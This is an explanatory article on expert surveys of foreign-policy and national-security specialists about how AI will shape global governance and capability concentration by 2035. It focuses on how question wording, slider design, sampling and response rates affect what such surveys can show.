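# Expert Surveys on AI and World Order: What Foreign-Policy Specialists Expect and How the Questions Shape Their Answers

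## What these surveys are and who has run them

In an expert survey about the future, people who know a field well state what they expect to happen in it by some later date. They may answer with a probability, a year, a point on a scale or a choice from a list. Since 2025, several think tanks and research institutes have run such surveys of specialists in foreign policy, national security and artificial intelligence (AI). The recurring topics are how countries will govern AI by the mid-2030s and who will be able to build the most advanced systems.

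The survey that covers both most fully comes from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank and membership organisation, which gathered 362 responses in spring 2026. Brandt and Segal presented the results in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* as a set of possible futures that governments, businesses and civic leaders could plan around.

### Why ask experts at all

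An insurer can price fire cover from decades of past fires, but people forecasting AI treaties have no comparable record. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed specialists on AI risks for much the same reason, since hard data on many of the risks are scarce and the field changes quickly. Policymakers consult experts in such cases. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, wanted to make that advice less anecdotal by asking several hundred people the same precise questions, in a form that anyone can later check.

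*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025), a study of European AI policy, describes the Collingridge dilemma, in which the risks of a technology are hard to foresee until it is widely used, and by then it is hard to regulate. A ministry that waits for evidence may therefore wait too long, so early judgments are useful even though they are imperfect.

Organisers run these surveys for different reasons. The Atlantic Council, another US think tank, surveys strategists every year. Peter Engelke, who leads the series, writes in *Global Foresight 2036* (2026) that the future is impossible to predict and that the point is to prepare for several versions of it. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), also a US think tank, wanted to learn what officials believe about AI. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026)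 start from the political scientist Robert Jervis's 1970s argument that many conflicts grow out of how leaders perceive their situation rather than out of the situation itself. An official who overrates AI in one area and dismisses it in another will make bad decisions in both, so it helps to know what officials think even where they are wrong.

That last purpose is the easiest to meet, because survey answers are direct evidence of what the respondents believe. They are evidence about 2035 only to the extent that the respondents can forecast that far ahead, which is much harder to establish.

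### Polls, tournaments and Delphi studies

Opinion pollsters try to recruit respondents who mirror a whole population. Organisers of expert surveys choose people for what they know, but no complete register of experts on AI and world order exists, so they invite people from a particular list or network, called a *sampling frame*. If a gym e-mails its members a survey about exercise, its frame is the membership list, and the survey misses everyone who never joined. CFR invited its individual and corporate members and the Council of Councils, its network of foreign-policy institutes around the world.

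These surveys often use a *convenience sample*, meaning that the organisers chose respondents they could reach rather than selecting them at random from a defined population. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues use the term for their own sample, which they built from professional contacts and the people those contacts suggested. A percentage from such a sample describes only the people who answered, and the margin of error used in election polls has no clear meaning for it.

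Polls and expert surveys are both vulnerable to the *framing effect*, in which the wording of a question changes people's answers even though its subject stays the same. For example, shoppers tend to think better of minced beef labelled "80 percent lean" than of the same beef labelled "20 percent fat". Expertise may reduce the effect, but there is no reason to assume that it eliminates it.

Participants in a forecasting tournament compete on accuracy, so the organisers need *resolvable questions*, which are questions that a stated, observable test can later settle. "Will Saturday be nice?" is too vague, but if the question is "Will the airport's gauge record more than a millimetre of rain on Saturday?", the organisers can score everybody once the day is over. The word "superforecaster" comes from these tournaments. It refers to people who finished in the top 2 percent in a year of a large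 tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, or who did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site.

A case in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) shows how strict the test has to be. The institute had asked when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered an end to foreign nationals' access to two models from the AI company Anthropic. The order closely resembled the event in question, but it did not count because both models had already been released.

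Questions that precise tend to be narrow. Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future* (2020) reported that crowds of forecasters do well on specific, near-term events but struggle with the large questions policymakers care about. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University tried to connect the two kinds of question through a project named Foretell. CSET's *Future Indices* explains that the center's researchers wrote three scenarios for technology and security over five years and tied them to trends forecasters could quantify, including US-China trade and the size of the Defense Department's AI grants. CFR instead asked the large question directly. Its respondents could address the whole shape of world order, but nobody will be able to score their answers as cleanly as a tournament forecast.

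A *Delphi study* is a survey in rounds, in which experts see a summary of the group's answers and may revise their own. Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds between September and November 2025. After the first, the experts saw charts of the others' answers and their anonymous comments, and could change their ratings. Anonymity keeps people from deferring to the most senior person present, and exchanging reasons resolves disagreements that arise only because people understood a definition differently.

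The classic Delphi survey aims at consensus. Ojanen and colleagues used a variant, the policy Delphi, which suits questions without a single right answer and aims to lay out the disagreements. They also loosened the format by showing second-round participants only general findings from the first round and by letting newcomers join. Only 12 of the 19 people in the second round had answered the first. The study is therefore closer to two linked surveys than to one panel revising its answers.

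### The two questions and their vocabulary

*Frontier AI* is AI at the leading edge of what is technically possible, so the standard moves as the technology advances. The questionnaire for CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order* describes the frontier as "a moving target, not today's benchmark" and instructs respondents to reason about where it will stand in 2035. The instruction matters because dozens of countries might by then be able to build a system as good as the best of 2026 and still be far from the frontier.

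*Capability concentration* means that only a few actors can build frontier AI, much as two companies make most large passenger jets. *Capability diffusion* means that many actors can build it independently, just as almost any town has someone who can bake bread from flour. Widespread use alone does not count as diffusion. A country whose citizens all use a foreign AI model is like a café that sells bread from a central bakery but can't make its own.

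The second factor is *governance coherence*, the degree to which major countries follow common, enforced rules on AI. Its opposite is *governance fragmentation*, in which major countries run separate, competing rule systems. Capability and governance can vary independently, and CFR combined them into four possible worlds.

Organisers also use *conditional questions*, which ask what would follow if a stated event happened, to learn what might change the experts' minds. CFR listed seven events, such as a government taking over a leading AI laboratory, and asked respondents how much each would shift their estimates if it occurred within three years. The answers don't show whether respondents expect these events to occur.

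### The main surveys

Six surveys supply most of the evidence. They differ in their respondents, time horizons and dates. The dates matter because AI changed a great deal between the first survey and the last.

| Survey | When experts answered | Respondents | Type of expert | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFR; results in Brandt and Segal | 30 April to 16 June 2026 | 362 | Foreign-policy specialists, mostly in North America | 2035 |
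| IST; results in Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | 30 April to 15 July 2026 | 111 | US national-security practitioners | Ten years; some questions to 2050 |
| Global Foresight 2036; Atlantic Council | 14 November to 5 December 2025 | 447 | Strategists and foresight practitioners from 72 countries | 2036 |
| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP); first results in Murphy and colleagues | Repeated waves since June 2025 | 339 at launch | Computer scientists, economists, AI industry staff, policy specialists | Varies; often 2030 and 2040 |
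| European policy Delphi; Ojanen and colleagues | Mid-2024; published December 2025 | 29 over two rounds | European policymakers, academics, think tanks, a few from industry | No single date; two decades in one question |
| MIT Delphi on AI risks; Saeri and colleagues | September to November 2025; published June 2026 | 272 | AI risk specialists from 37 countries | Five years, to 2030 |

Only CFR built its whole questionnaire around AI governance and capability. The Atlantic Council's survey covers AI as one topic among many, including NATO, Taiwan and nuclear weapons. Its best-known AI result, reported in *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026), is that 58 percent of respondents expect artificial general intelligence, a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities in any task, by 2036. This result does not show how many countries or companies could build such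 a system.

LEAP differs from the other surveys because the Forecasting Research Institute questions the same panel repeatedly. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the eighth wave, which for the first time repeated a question from the summer of 2025, on AI's effect on society by 2040. The Atlantic Council also repeats questions from year to year, but changes in its results may reflect a different mix of respondents, which is less likely with a standing panel.

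Most of these projects had outside funding. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation supported CFR's project. Researchers at the University of Queensland and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran the MIT Delphi, and Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for it. Saeri and colleagues state that the bank reviewed the design but had no influence on the data or the analysis. The donor Craig Falls and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy supported LEAP. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* lists a two-year grant of $1,071,000 under potential risks from advanced AI.

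IST's partner and supporter was the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that also hosts a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligent AI until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. Sponsorship is relevant to which questions a survey asks, and IST's respondents answered many about losing control of AI. But none of this shows that a sponsor biased the results.

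Some of the six surveys in the table also have people in common. The IST report has four authors, two of whom work at the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP. The report's first author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, also co-wrote the MIT Delphi. When two of these surveys agree, some of the agreement may come from a fairly small community asking itself similar questions.

### Means, medians and percentiles

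The *mean* is the ordinary average, the sum of the answers divided by how many there are. The *median* is the middle answer when they are put in order. Suppose five people score governance coherence at 10, 20, 29, 35 and 66 out of 100. The mean is 32, higher than the median of 29, because the one high score raises the mean without affecting the median.

A *percentile* is the value below which a given percentage of answers fall, so a quarter of the answers lie below the 25th percentile, half below the 50th (the median) and nine-tenths below the 90th. Percentiles can also describe one person's uncertainty, which is easy to confuse with the spread of answers across a group. Murphy and colleagues asked each expert what share of US working hours generative AI would assist in 2030. The experts' median central forecast was 18 percent and their median 25th-percentile forecast was 9 percent, so the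 typical expert saw a three-in-four chance that the share would be at least 9 percent. These two figures don't show how much the experts differed from one another.

The invented scores above have the same mean and median as CFR's real ones. Brandt and Segal found broad agreement that governance rules will stay fragmented, with coherence scores clustered near 30 out of 100 (mean 32, median 29). They found a split on capability, with 46 percent expecting concentration and 54 percent expecting diffusion. Only 10 percent chose a score between 40 and 60.

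The governance answers form one cluster, so a mean or a median describes the typical respondent fairly well. The capability answers form a *bimodal distribution*, meaning two separate clusters with few answers in between. Averaging them would suggest a moderate view that few of the experts hold. The 54 percent is a narrow majority in a convenience sample, and a slightly different group of invitees could have reversed it.

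## Turning the future of world order into survey questions

CFR's respondents gave those scores by dragging two sliders, in a part of the questionnaire that CFR expected to take about two minutes. To interpret a score of 29 or 66, a reader needs to know how CFR labelled the ends of each slider and what it left unlabelled in between.

### The opening note and the two sliders

CFR split its questionnaire into four sections and told respondents to allow ten to twelve minutes. The note on frontier AI as a moving target comes before the first question and applies throughout, unless a question specifies otherwise. That is the right place for it, but anyone who skimmed the introduction and missed it may have answered about the models of 2026.

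The capability question is "By 2035, how concentrated or diffused do you expect frontier AI capabilities to be?" CFR's slider runs from "Highly concentrated (2-3 actors capable of building frontier systems)" on the left to "Widely distributed (dozens of actors with independent frontier development capacity)" on the right.

The governance question has the same form: "By 2035, how coherent or fragmented do you expect international AI governance to be?" The left end of the slider is "Fully coherent: all major countries adhere to common rules with enforcement mechanisms", and the right end is "Fully fragmented: each major country operates its own competing framework". Both sliders run from 0 on the left to 100 on the right.

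After each slider, respondents rated their confidence on a five-point scale from "Not confident" to "Extremely confident". These ratings take seconds to collect but are hard to use. If two people both choose 70 and "Slightly confident", one may mean a range of 60 to 80 and the other anything above 30.

### Four named futures

Cutting each slider in half gives four combinations, and CFR named each one.

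| | Concentrated capability | Diffused capability |
|---|---|---|
| **Fragmented governance** | Contested Hegemony | Fragmented Multipolarity |
| **Coherent governance** | Regulated Bipolarity | Inclusive Governance |

Respondents ranked the four from most stabilising to most destabilising. CFR added that stability concerned great-power conflict, crisis and systemic disruption, and did not mean preserving any particular existing order. This was a useful precaution, because some respondents might otherwise have treated any loss of US influence as instability. (Read literally, the note equates stability with the *likelihood* of conflict, but it's hard to imagine anyone taking it that way.)

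The names are more of a problem. In international relations, hegemony means dominance by one state, bipolarity means two great powers and multipolarity means several. Contested Hegemony and Regulated Bipolarity have the same capability level on CFR's axes, but the first name suggests one leading power and the second suggests two. Respondents comparing them may have been thinking about the number of great powers as well as the rules. The adjectives "contested" and "fragmented" also sound like trouble, while "regulated" and "inclusive" sound calm, so a respondent could produce a plausible ranking from the names alone.

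Scholars disagree about whether the number of great powers determines stability. An essay from CIRSD, a foreign-policy think tank, argues that this number cannot predict how well an international order functions. The essay counts the Cold War, the years after it and the present as ordered periods, despite the proxy wars. Respondents who share that view would look mainly at the governance half of each future. Others may have learned that two-power systems are the most stable, and the word "bipolarity" would affect their answers. CFR could have measured the effect of the names by showing them to half the respondents and showing the other half only the descriptions.

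### Events, policy questions and the respondent profile

The second section of the questionnaire contains the seven conditional questions, each with one rating for capability and one for governance. The events are:

- an open-source release that matches frontier models
- a serious AI accident or security incident with international repercussions
- a military conflict or acute crisis between the United States and China
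- a binding international treaty or governance framework
- a coalition of Global South states that starts training frontier-class models independently
- the nationalisation of a leading AI laboratory
- large protests against AI

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 RAND study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, makes a good case for conditional questions of this kind. It recommends them because policymakers can't tell from a probability alone whether their own actions would change it.

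However, the wording of some of CFR's events nearly settles the answer on one of the two axes. Adopting a binding treaty is almost by definition a step towards coherence, and a new coalition training frontier-class models is itself a case of diffusion. For these two events, answers about the other axis are more informative, such as what a treaty would do to capability. The US-China item also covers everything from a naval standoff to a war, which could have quite different effects.

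The third section has fourteen policy questions under six headings.

| Heading | Subject of each question | Answer format |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Chance of a binding treaty with verification | Five-point scale |
| | Who would drive a binding framework, if one emerges | Single choice |
| | Who will set global AI standards in practice | Single choice |
| Great-power competition | AI's effect on the stability of US-China relations | Five-point scale |
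| | Which countries will be at the frontier | Single choice |
| State and non-state actors | Non-state actors' leverage relative to states | Five-point scale |
| | Which type of non-state actor will gain most | Single choice |
| Economic order | How productivity gains will be distributed | Single choice |
| | Regions and sectors most affected | Optional text |
| | How new development paths for the Global South would arise | Single choice |
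| Escalation and stability | Military AI's effect on the chance of great-power conflict | Five-point scale |
| | Sources of escalation risk | Ranking |
| Institutional adaptation | Whether domestic institutions will keep pace with AI | Five-point scale |
| | Where the gap is most likely to cause instability | Single choice |

The treaty question is by far the most precise. To count, a treaty must be in force, be legally binding and include verification beyond voluntary reporting. CFR cited as a comparison the safeguards system of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons.

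The respondent profile comes last, and every field is optional. CFR asked about professional domain, region, sector, age, gender and how often people use large language models at work and at home. Respondents also rated their familiarity with AI technology and with international relations from 1 to 5. These ratings depend on whom people compare themselves with, so a diplomat who reads more about AI than her colleagues may choose 4, and so may an engineer who trains models for a living.

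### What a slider score can mean

The coherent end of the governance slider combines several conditions. All major countries must take part, their rules must be common and someone must enforce them. The fragmented end assumes that every major country has a framework of its own. Several quite plausible worlds fit neither description:

- All the major countries sign the same safety rules, but nobody checks compliance.
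- No major country regulates frontier AI at all, so there are neither common rules nor competing ones.
- The United States and its allies enforce one set of rules, and China and its partners enforce another.

A respondent who expects the unenforced treaty might choose 25 because the rules are shared, or 70 because nobody enforces them. Another who expects two blocs might also choose 70. If both chose 70, they would appear to agree even though they expect different worlds.

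The capability slider measures only the number of builders, but it is unclear what number each position between its ends represents. Suppose that 0 stands for three builders, 100 stands for thirty-six, and a respondent expects twelve. If every additional builder moves the slider by the same amount, twelve belongs at 27, because it is 9 builders above the minimum in a range of 33. If every doubling moves it by the same amount, twelve belongs at 56, since log(12/3) ÷ log(36/3) is about 0.56. Both readings are reasonable. It is also unclear whether "actors" means companies or countries.

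The difference between 27 and 56 matters because of how CFR reported the results. Brandt and Segal divided the capability answers into 46 percent who foresee two to three actors and 54 percent who foresee dozens, using 50 as a boundary that respondents never saw. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, they similarly write that more than 80 percent expect fragmented governance, but that figure includes everyone who placed the slider on the fragmented side of the middle, whether they chose 55 or 100.

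This criticism weakens the labels more than the broad findings. Few capability scores fell near the boundary, and 52 percent of respondents placed governance within 30 points of the fragmented end, so it is fair to conclude that most lean towards fragmentation. The claim that 54 percent expect dozens of frontier developers is much less safe.

Brandt and Segal also reverse the scale when they report the answers. Respondents saw coherence at 0 and fragmentation at 100, but the published figures are *coherence* scores, with higher numbers for more coherence. Subtracting a score from 100 converts it to the other scale, so the published mean of 32 is a raw mean of 68, and the published median of 29 is a raw 71. A reader who compared the published 32 with the original questionnaire would wrongly conclude that the experts expect fairly coherent governance. Brandt and Segal reverse the capability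 scale too. In a breakdown by age, they give one group a median of 67 for *concentration*, which is 33 on the slider that respondents used.

### How the slider itself affects answers

Even a well-labelled slider can influence people's answers. *Clicks, Drags, and Whips* (Blumberg, 2025) describes ten experiments by Melanie Brucks of Columbia University and Jonathan Levav of Stanford, with nearly 23,000 participants. People who dragged a slider chose answers closer to its starting point than people who clicked buttons. Moving the starting point to the right moved answers to the right too. Brucks and Levav think people form their judgment while dragging, so they give more attention to the options they pass first. The researchers also noticed "whipping", in which people who already know they want an extreme answer swipe straight to the end.

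The effect is small. On an eight-point scale for the statement "I am bossy", slider users averaged 3.77 and button users 4.02. A proportional shift on CFR's scale would be about four points, far too little to explain a raw governance mean of 68. A pull towards the centre also could not have created the two clusters on capability, because it would have put more answers between them.

A slider's starting position matters most on long scales. In four experiments reported in *Where Should I Start?*, significantly more people chose 25, 50, 75 or 100 on a 101-point scale when the slider started at that value. There was no consistent effect on 21-point or 7-point scales. Hiding the slider until respondents clicked the scale removed the default position, but more people then left the 101-point questions blank.

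CFR apparently built its survey in SurveyMonkey, judging by the links in the exported questionnaire, and the software offers some simple remedies. According to SurveyMonkey's *Slider Question*, designers can label the centre as well as the ends, choose the starting position and make the slider move in steps of 5, which would give 21 positions. The software also treats an untouched slider as unanswered, so the starting position isn't recorded as an answer when someone skips a question. CFR labelled only the ends. A centre label such as "about ten actors" would have defined the middle of the capability scale.

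### Choosing another format

Each of the alternatives has its own costs.

| Format | Main advantage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0–100 slider | Quick, and allows for degrees | Unlabelled points have no agreed meaning |
| Five-point likelihood scale | Quick and familiar | People attach different probabilities to "likely" |
| Single choice | Describes concrete outcomes | Options can overlap or leave gaps |
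| Ranking | Forces respondents to set priorities | Hides ties and the distances between items |
| 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles | Records uncertainty in units that events can test | Slow, and easy to get wrong |
| Delphi rounds | Bring out reasons and misunderstandings | Take weeks, and people drop out |

Buttons are often a safer choice than sliders. *Sliders, visual analogue scales, or buttons* reports an experiment in which slider bars led to more unanswered questions and lower average scores than buttons did. Typing a number avoids dragging, but YouGov's *Comparing slider scales to textboxes for survey responses* notes that people who type tend to favour numbers ending in 0 or 5.

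On a five-point likelihood scale, one expert may use "likely" to mean 60 percent and another 85 percent. The middle option, "Neither likely nor unlikely", is even more ambiguous, because experts choose it both when they see even odds and when they have no idea. Saeri and colleagues reduced this ambiguity by defining every level of their five-point severity scale and having experts spread probability across the levels. "Catastrophic", for example, meant more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

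Even careful definitions leave gaps. Under the thresholds Saeri and colleagues set, "severe" financial harm stops at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fits no level. Their scale also had no category for harm to AI systems. They told experts to adapt the human-rights column for that risk, and several replied that their ratings reflected confusion about the framing more than any view of the risk's importance.

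Single-choice questions need options that don't overlap. On productivity gains, CFR offered both "a small number of private actors, regardless of geography" and "advanced economies". Someone who expects a handful of American companies to collect most of the gains could reasonably pick either. Brandt and Segal sensibly report the combined share for the two options, 68 percent, which is much more informative than the split between the options.

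### How IST built and cleaned its survey

IST asked far more of its respondents than CFR did. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues developed the questions between January and March 2026 with advice from the Forecasting Research Institute and other specialists, then piloted the survey inside IST and with outside experts. The final version had more than 70 questions, took 30 to 50 minutes and paid $150. Respondents could complete it over several sittings. They saw detailed questions on cyber, nuclear, or biological and chemical weapons only if they knew that field.

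The extra time allowed for more varied questions. Respondents ranked their top three threats, divided 100 points among areas for funding and typed in their own dates and probabilities. Many questions had an "unsure" option. When IST asked how much catastrophic risk society should accept in return for AI leadership, 24 percent said they were too uncertain to name a limit. CFR's sliders were compulsory and had no such option, so a respondent without a view had to pick a number or abandon the survey.

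Everyone in the IST survey saw the answer options in the same order. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that this may have favoured options near the top of a list. Shuffling the order for each respondent would spread any such advantage evenly across the options, though it wouldn't stop people from favouring the top.

For its timeline questions, IST asked for 10th, 50th and 90th percentile forecasts. Someone who answers 2028, 2032 and 2050 thinks the event has one chance in ten of happening by the first of those years, even odds by the second and nine chances in ten by the third. The years must therefore rise or stay the same. An answer of 2032, 2028 and 2050 would give the event a 50 percent chance of happening by 2028 but only a 10 percent chance by 2032, which is impossible.

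Seventeen of the 111 respondents gave their 10th-, 50th- and 90th-percentile forecasts in an impossible order, and two more gave them exactly backwards. IST assumed that those two had mixed up the labels, so it put their years in order. For the other seventeen, it kept only the 50th-percentile forecast. This was cautious, but it assumes that people who misunderstood the 10th and 90th percentiles still understood the 50th.

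The rest of the data was much cleaner. Seven people chose "unsure" or a similar option alongside a real answer, and IST kept their responses. It found no invalid rankings and no probabilities outside 0 to 100. The survey software checked number ranges and rankings as people answered, but it evidently accepted percentiles in any order. An on-screen warning would probably have caught most of the nineteen errors while respondents could still correct them.

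Percentile questions also need a "never" option. Twenty respondents said that AI would never go from human level to far beyond it, a view they could not express by naming a year.

### The European Delphi

Ojanen and colleagues tested their questions at an expert roundtable in Brussels in October 2023. In April 2024 they invited 203 specialists to the first round, which had 18 items and ran for three weeks. Twenty-two people answered. The second round, in May and June 2024, focused on specific policies and had 12 items and 19 respondents.

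In eight of the first-round items, experts rated a statement on two five-point scales, one for how probable it was and one for how desirable. One statement was that robust instruments of global AI governance would exist by the end of the decade. If asked only about probability, an expert who badly wants a treaty may let that hope raise the forecast. The second scale lets experts record the hope separately, and it lets the researchers see where expectations differ from preferences.

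Each rating and ranking question had a comment box, and the comments revealed problems that the numbers alone would not have shown. Respondents found some ranking questions difficult because they considered several options equally important, so the researchers dropped rankings from the second round. They also discarded the results of a question about priorities for European AI governance. Respondents were meant to rate each priority separately from 1 to 5, but some ranked them instead, using each number once.

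Ojanen and colleagues reported "high" consensus when more than 80 percent of answers fell on two neighbouring points of the scale, which can overstate agreement. For example, they reported high consensus on whether governments would severely restrict larger AI models on safety grounds, although 41 percent of the experts said this was unlikely and another 41 percent were neutral. The experts agreed only in the sense that few of them thought it likely.

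### Rewriting the governance slider

CFR might have been able to ask about governance in a way that events would settle. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) suggests easing the trade-off between precision and relevance by replacing one large question with a cluster of small ones, each closely linked to the outcome of interest but only weakly linked to the other questions.

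*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) includes a useful checklist for writing smaller questions based on a larger one. Every term needs a definition, the questions shouldn't repeat one another, the answers shouldn't be nearly certain in advance, and each question must make sense to someone who hasn't seen the larger one.

CFR's treaty question is a good starting point. The governance slider could become:

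1. **Common rules.** On 31 December 2035, will the United States, China and the European Union all be parties to a treaty in force that places legally binding duties on developers of general-purpose AI models?
2. **Enforcement.** By 31 December 2035, will foreign or international inspectors have examined at least one AI developer or data centre in the United States and at least one in China, under an agreement that both governments have joined?
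3. **Separate national rules.** On 31 December 2035, how many of the United States, China and the European Union will legally require developers to obtain government approval before releasing their most capable general-purpose model?

Experts would give one probability for the treaty and another for the inspections. For national approval, they would divide 100 percent among the answers 0, 1, 2 and 3. The treaty's official list of parties would settle the first question, public statements by the inspectors or both governments would settle the second, and published law would settle the third. The phrase "their most capable" lets the standard change as the technology advances, so nobody has to decide where the frontier lies in 2035.

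Respondents can now describe worlds that had no place on the slider. Shared but unenforced rules would mean a treaty without inspections, while a world without rules would have no treaty, inspections or approval requirements. If there is no treaty but all three have approval requirements, governance is closer to CFR's fragmented end.

The new questions have gaps too. Three national approval systems might be compatible, so the third question is only a rough sign of competition. Separate probabilities also don't give the probability of a combination. An expert who puts the treaty at 20 percent and inspections at 10 percent could put a treaty without inspections anywhere between 10 and 20 percent, so a designer interested in that outcome has to ask about it directly. If nearly everyone in a pilot puts inspections below 2 percent, the designer will learn little from the question and needs to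 ask about a milder step, such as whether the governments exchange safety-test results.

CFR could do all this and still keep its four futures. *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2021) proposes combining scenarios with probability judgments, and Karger and colleagues recommend a mixture of questions with different strengths. A future survey could keep the slider for the broad picture and add these three questions beneath it, with a second deadline at the end of 2028 so that the first forecasts can be scored well before 2035.

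## Choosing the experts and seeing who answered

Different experts can give very different answers to the same well-written question. Organisers therefore have to decide what counts as expertise before they send invitations, and readers need to know who replied in order to interpret the percentages.

### What makes someone an expert

No exam or licence identifies an expert on AI and world order, so survey organisers rely on other signs of expertise. Each sign brings in people with particular careers and, often, particular views.

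| Sign of expertise | Who qualifies | Likely slant |
|---|---|---|
| Office held | Current and former officials | Focus on governments and on their own country's interests |
| Publications | Academics and other researchers | Misses people who work in secret or for companies |
| Membership | People whom existing members approve | Established careers and mainstream opinions |
| Self-rating | People who consider themselves knowledgeable | Favours the confident |
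| Forecasting record | People who scored well on past questions | Skill at short-range questions, sometimes without deep knowledge of the field |

The last column lists plausible tendencies, and many individuals won't fit them. Most organisers choose respondents mainly in one way, but the Forecasting Research Institute surveys superforecasters alongside its specialists, so it can compare people chosen in two different ways.

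CFR chose its experts by membership. According to CFR's *Individual Membership*, a candidate needs a nomination from a current member and letters from three or four other people, and the board then elects the new members. The criteria include expertise, involvement in international affairs and "standing among peers", but don't mention AI. Only US citizens and permanent residents who have applied for citizenship can join. Members probably favour candidates whose work they already respect, so unorthodox thinkers may find it harder to get in.

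Respondents also rated themselves as more familiar with international relations than with AI technology. Brandt and Segal report that 73 percent gave themselves 4 or 5 out of 5 for international relations, against 39 percent for AI technology. For international relations, 36 percent gave themselves a 5, but only 11 percent did for AI. Many of them were therefore better placed to judge whether governments will agree on rules than how many organisations will be able to build frontier AI.

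IST mainly sought people with government experience. Eighty-seven percent of its respondents serve or have served in the US government, with a median of ten years' service. Ninety-three percent of all respondents have worked on AI policy, risk or strategy at some level. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues wanted to fill a gap left by earlier surveys of technologists, including one of 2,778 published AI researchers. A former National Security Council director probably knows more than those researchers about how the US government would react to an AI accident, but less about what the next model will be able to do.

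### How the organisers found people

CFR sent its invitations by e-mail. Individual members, who numbered 5,308 in 2024, are by far the largest invited group for which CFR has given figures. The corporate programme has more than 120 companies, which pay $50,000 to $100,000 depending on their membership level, according to CFR's *Membership*.

IST sent 350 invitations to its professional contacts and to people they suggested, a method called snowball sampling. Of the 111 people who finished, 16 answered in an interview. The interviews helped raise the number of completions, but may have led people to give more respectable answers than they would have given alone at a screen.

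Snowball sampling works well for groups that strangers can't easily reach. At IST's launch event, Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute said that her organisation had found national-security officials very difficult to recruit (Mauro 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*). But people tend to recommend colleagues who share their interests, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may contain too many people who regard AI as an important policy issue.

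The foreword to the IST report is less careful, describing a sample of more than 100 as large enough to ensure that the group "was not overly biased in either direction". A larger sample doesn't correct bias in how people were recruited. If IST had recruited another hundred people through the same contacts, the group would probably have had the same slant.

The Atlantic Council drew its respondents from its own network, and the mix changes from year to year. *Welcome to 2035* (2025) had 357 respondents, just under 55 percent of them US citizens. The latest edition, a year later, had 447, of whom 52 percent were US citizens. About three-quarters of its respondents were over 50, compared with 66 percent in *Welcome to 2034* (2024). Over these three surveys, the share expecting China to try to take Taiwan by force rose from 50 to 65 and then 70 percent. Part of that rise could come from the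 changing mix of respondents, though opinion may well have moved too.

Political scientists have studied which recruitment methods work on busy, prominent people. Vis and Stolwijk (2020), in *Conducting quantitative studies with the participation of political elites*, compared response rates in 342 surveys of politicians and candidates across 58 countries. Face-to-face surveys had the highest response rates. After adjusting for country, type of politician, year and survey project, rates were 14 percentage points lower than face-to-face for surveys sent both on paper and online, 21 points lower for mainly paper surveys and 23 points lower for mainly online ones.

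Vis and Stolwijk also questioned 23 researchers who had run such studies. Many stressed the importance of the first contact, preferably made by a senior person the politician knows, and of persistence afterwards. Two or three reminders are common, though one team reported making up to nine contacts to secure an interview. Duck of Minerva's *Elite Experiments* (2021), a post on an international-relations blog, adds that elites were more willing to take part when they were assured of anonymity and understood what they would gain.

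IST's approach matches much of this advice. It used personal contacts, promised confidentiality and offered some people an interview. The $150 payment may have mattered less. In a 1979 experiment that Vis and Stolwijk describe, a researcher offered $25 or $50 to some of almost 300 experts in 60 countries. The response rate was slightly higher among those offered money, but the difference was not statistically significant. Adjusted for inflation, $50 in 1979 was worth more than $150 is now.

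### Response rates and drop-out

The response rate was 32 percent (111 of 350) for IST's survey and 11 percent for the first round of the European Delphi. Brandt and Segal don't say how many people CFR invited. If CFR e-mailed all 5,308 individual members on its roll, its response rate was at most 7 percent, and probably lower because the 362 responses also include people from companies and foreign institutes.

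A low response rate doesn't necessarily bias the results. Vis and Stolwijk cite an experiment on US state legislators in which about 30 percent answered by mail and 10 percent online, yet both groups resembled the legislators as a whole. Results can still be biased if the people who answer differ from those who don't on the subject of the survey. Someone fascinated by AI is more likely to open an e-mail about AI in 2035, and may also expect more change.

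Researchers who survey politicians can check whether respondents differ from non-respondents in age, gender and party, because these are public for every member of a parliament. CFR could run a similar check with its membership records. Its younger members were probably less likely to answer. In one year CFR admitted 195 "term members", who are between 30 and 36 when they join and stay for five years. If that intake is typical, there are nearly 1,000 of them, or 18 percent of the membership. Even if only a quarter of these were under 35, that age group would make up nearly 5 percent of the membership, compared with 1 percent of the respondents who gave their age.

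Some respondents also left the CFR survey before finishing it. Of the 362 respondents, 237 answered every section and 119 answered only the first two, which contained the sliders and the seven possible events. About a third fewer people therefore answered the policy questions, such as the one on the chance of a binding treaty, than answered the slider questions.

Only 232 people filled in any of the optional profile at the end, so Brandt and Segal's figure of 84 percent based in North America is a share of those 232. The location of the other 130 is unknown. IST put its background questions at the beginning, in a section that everyone completed. This order makes people fill in a form before they reach anything interesting, and a question about their rank or employer may lead them to answer as a representative of it. It is still the better choice for a survey that expects to lose a third of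 its respondents.

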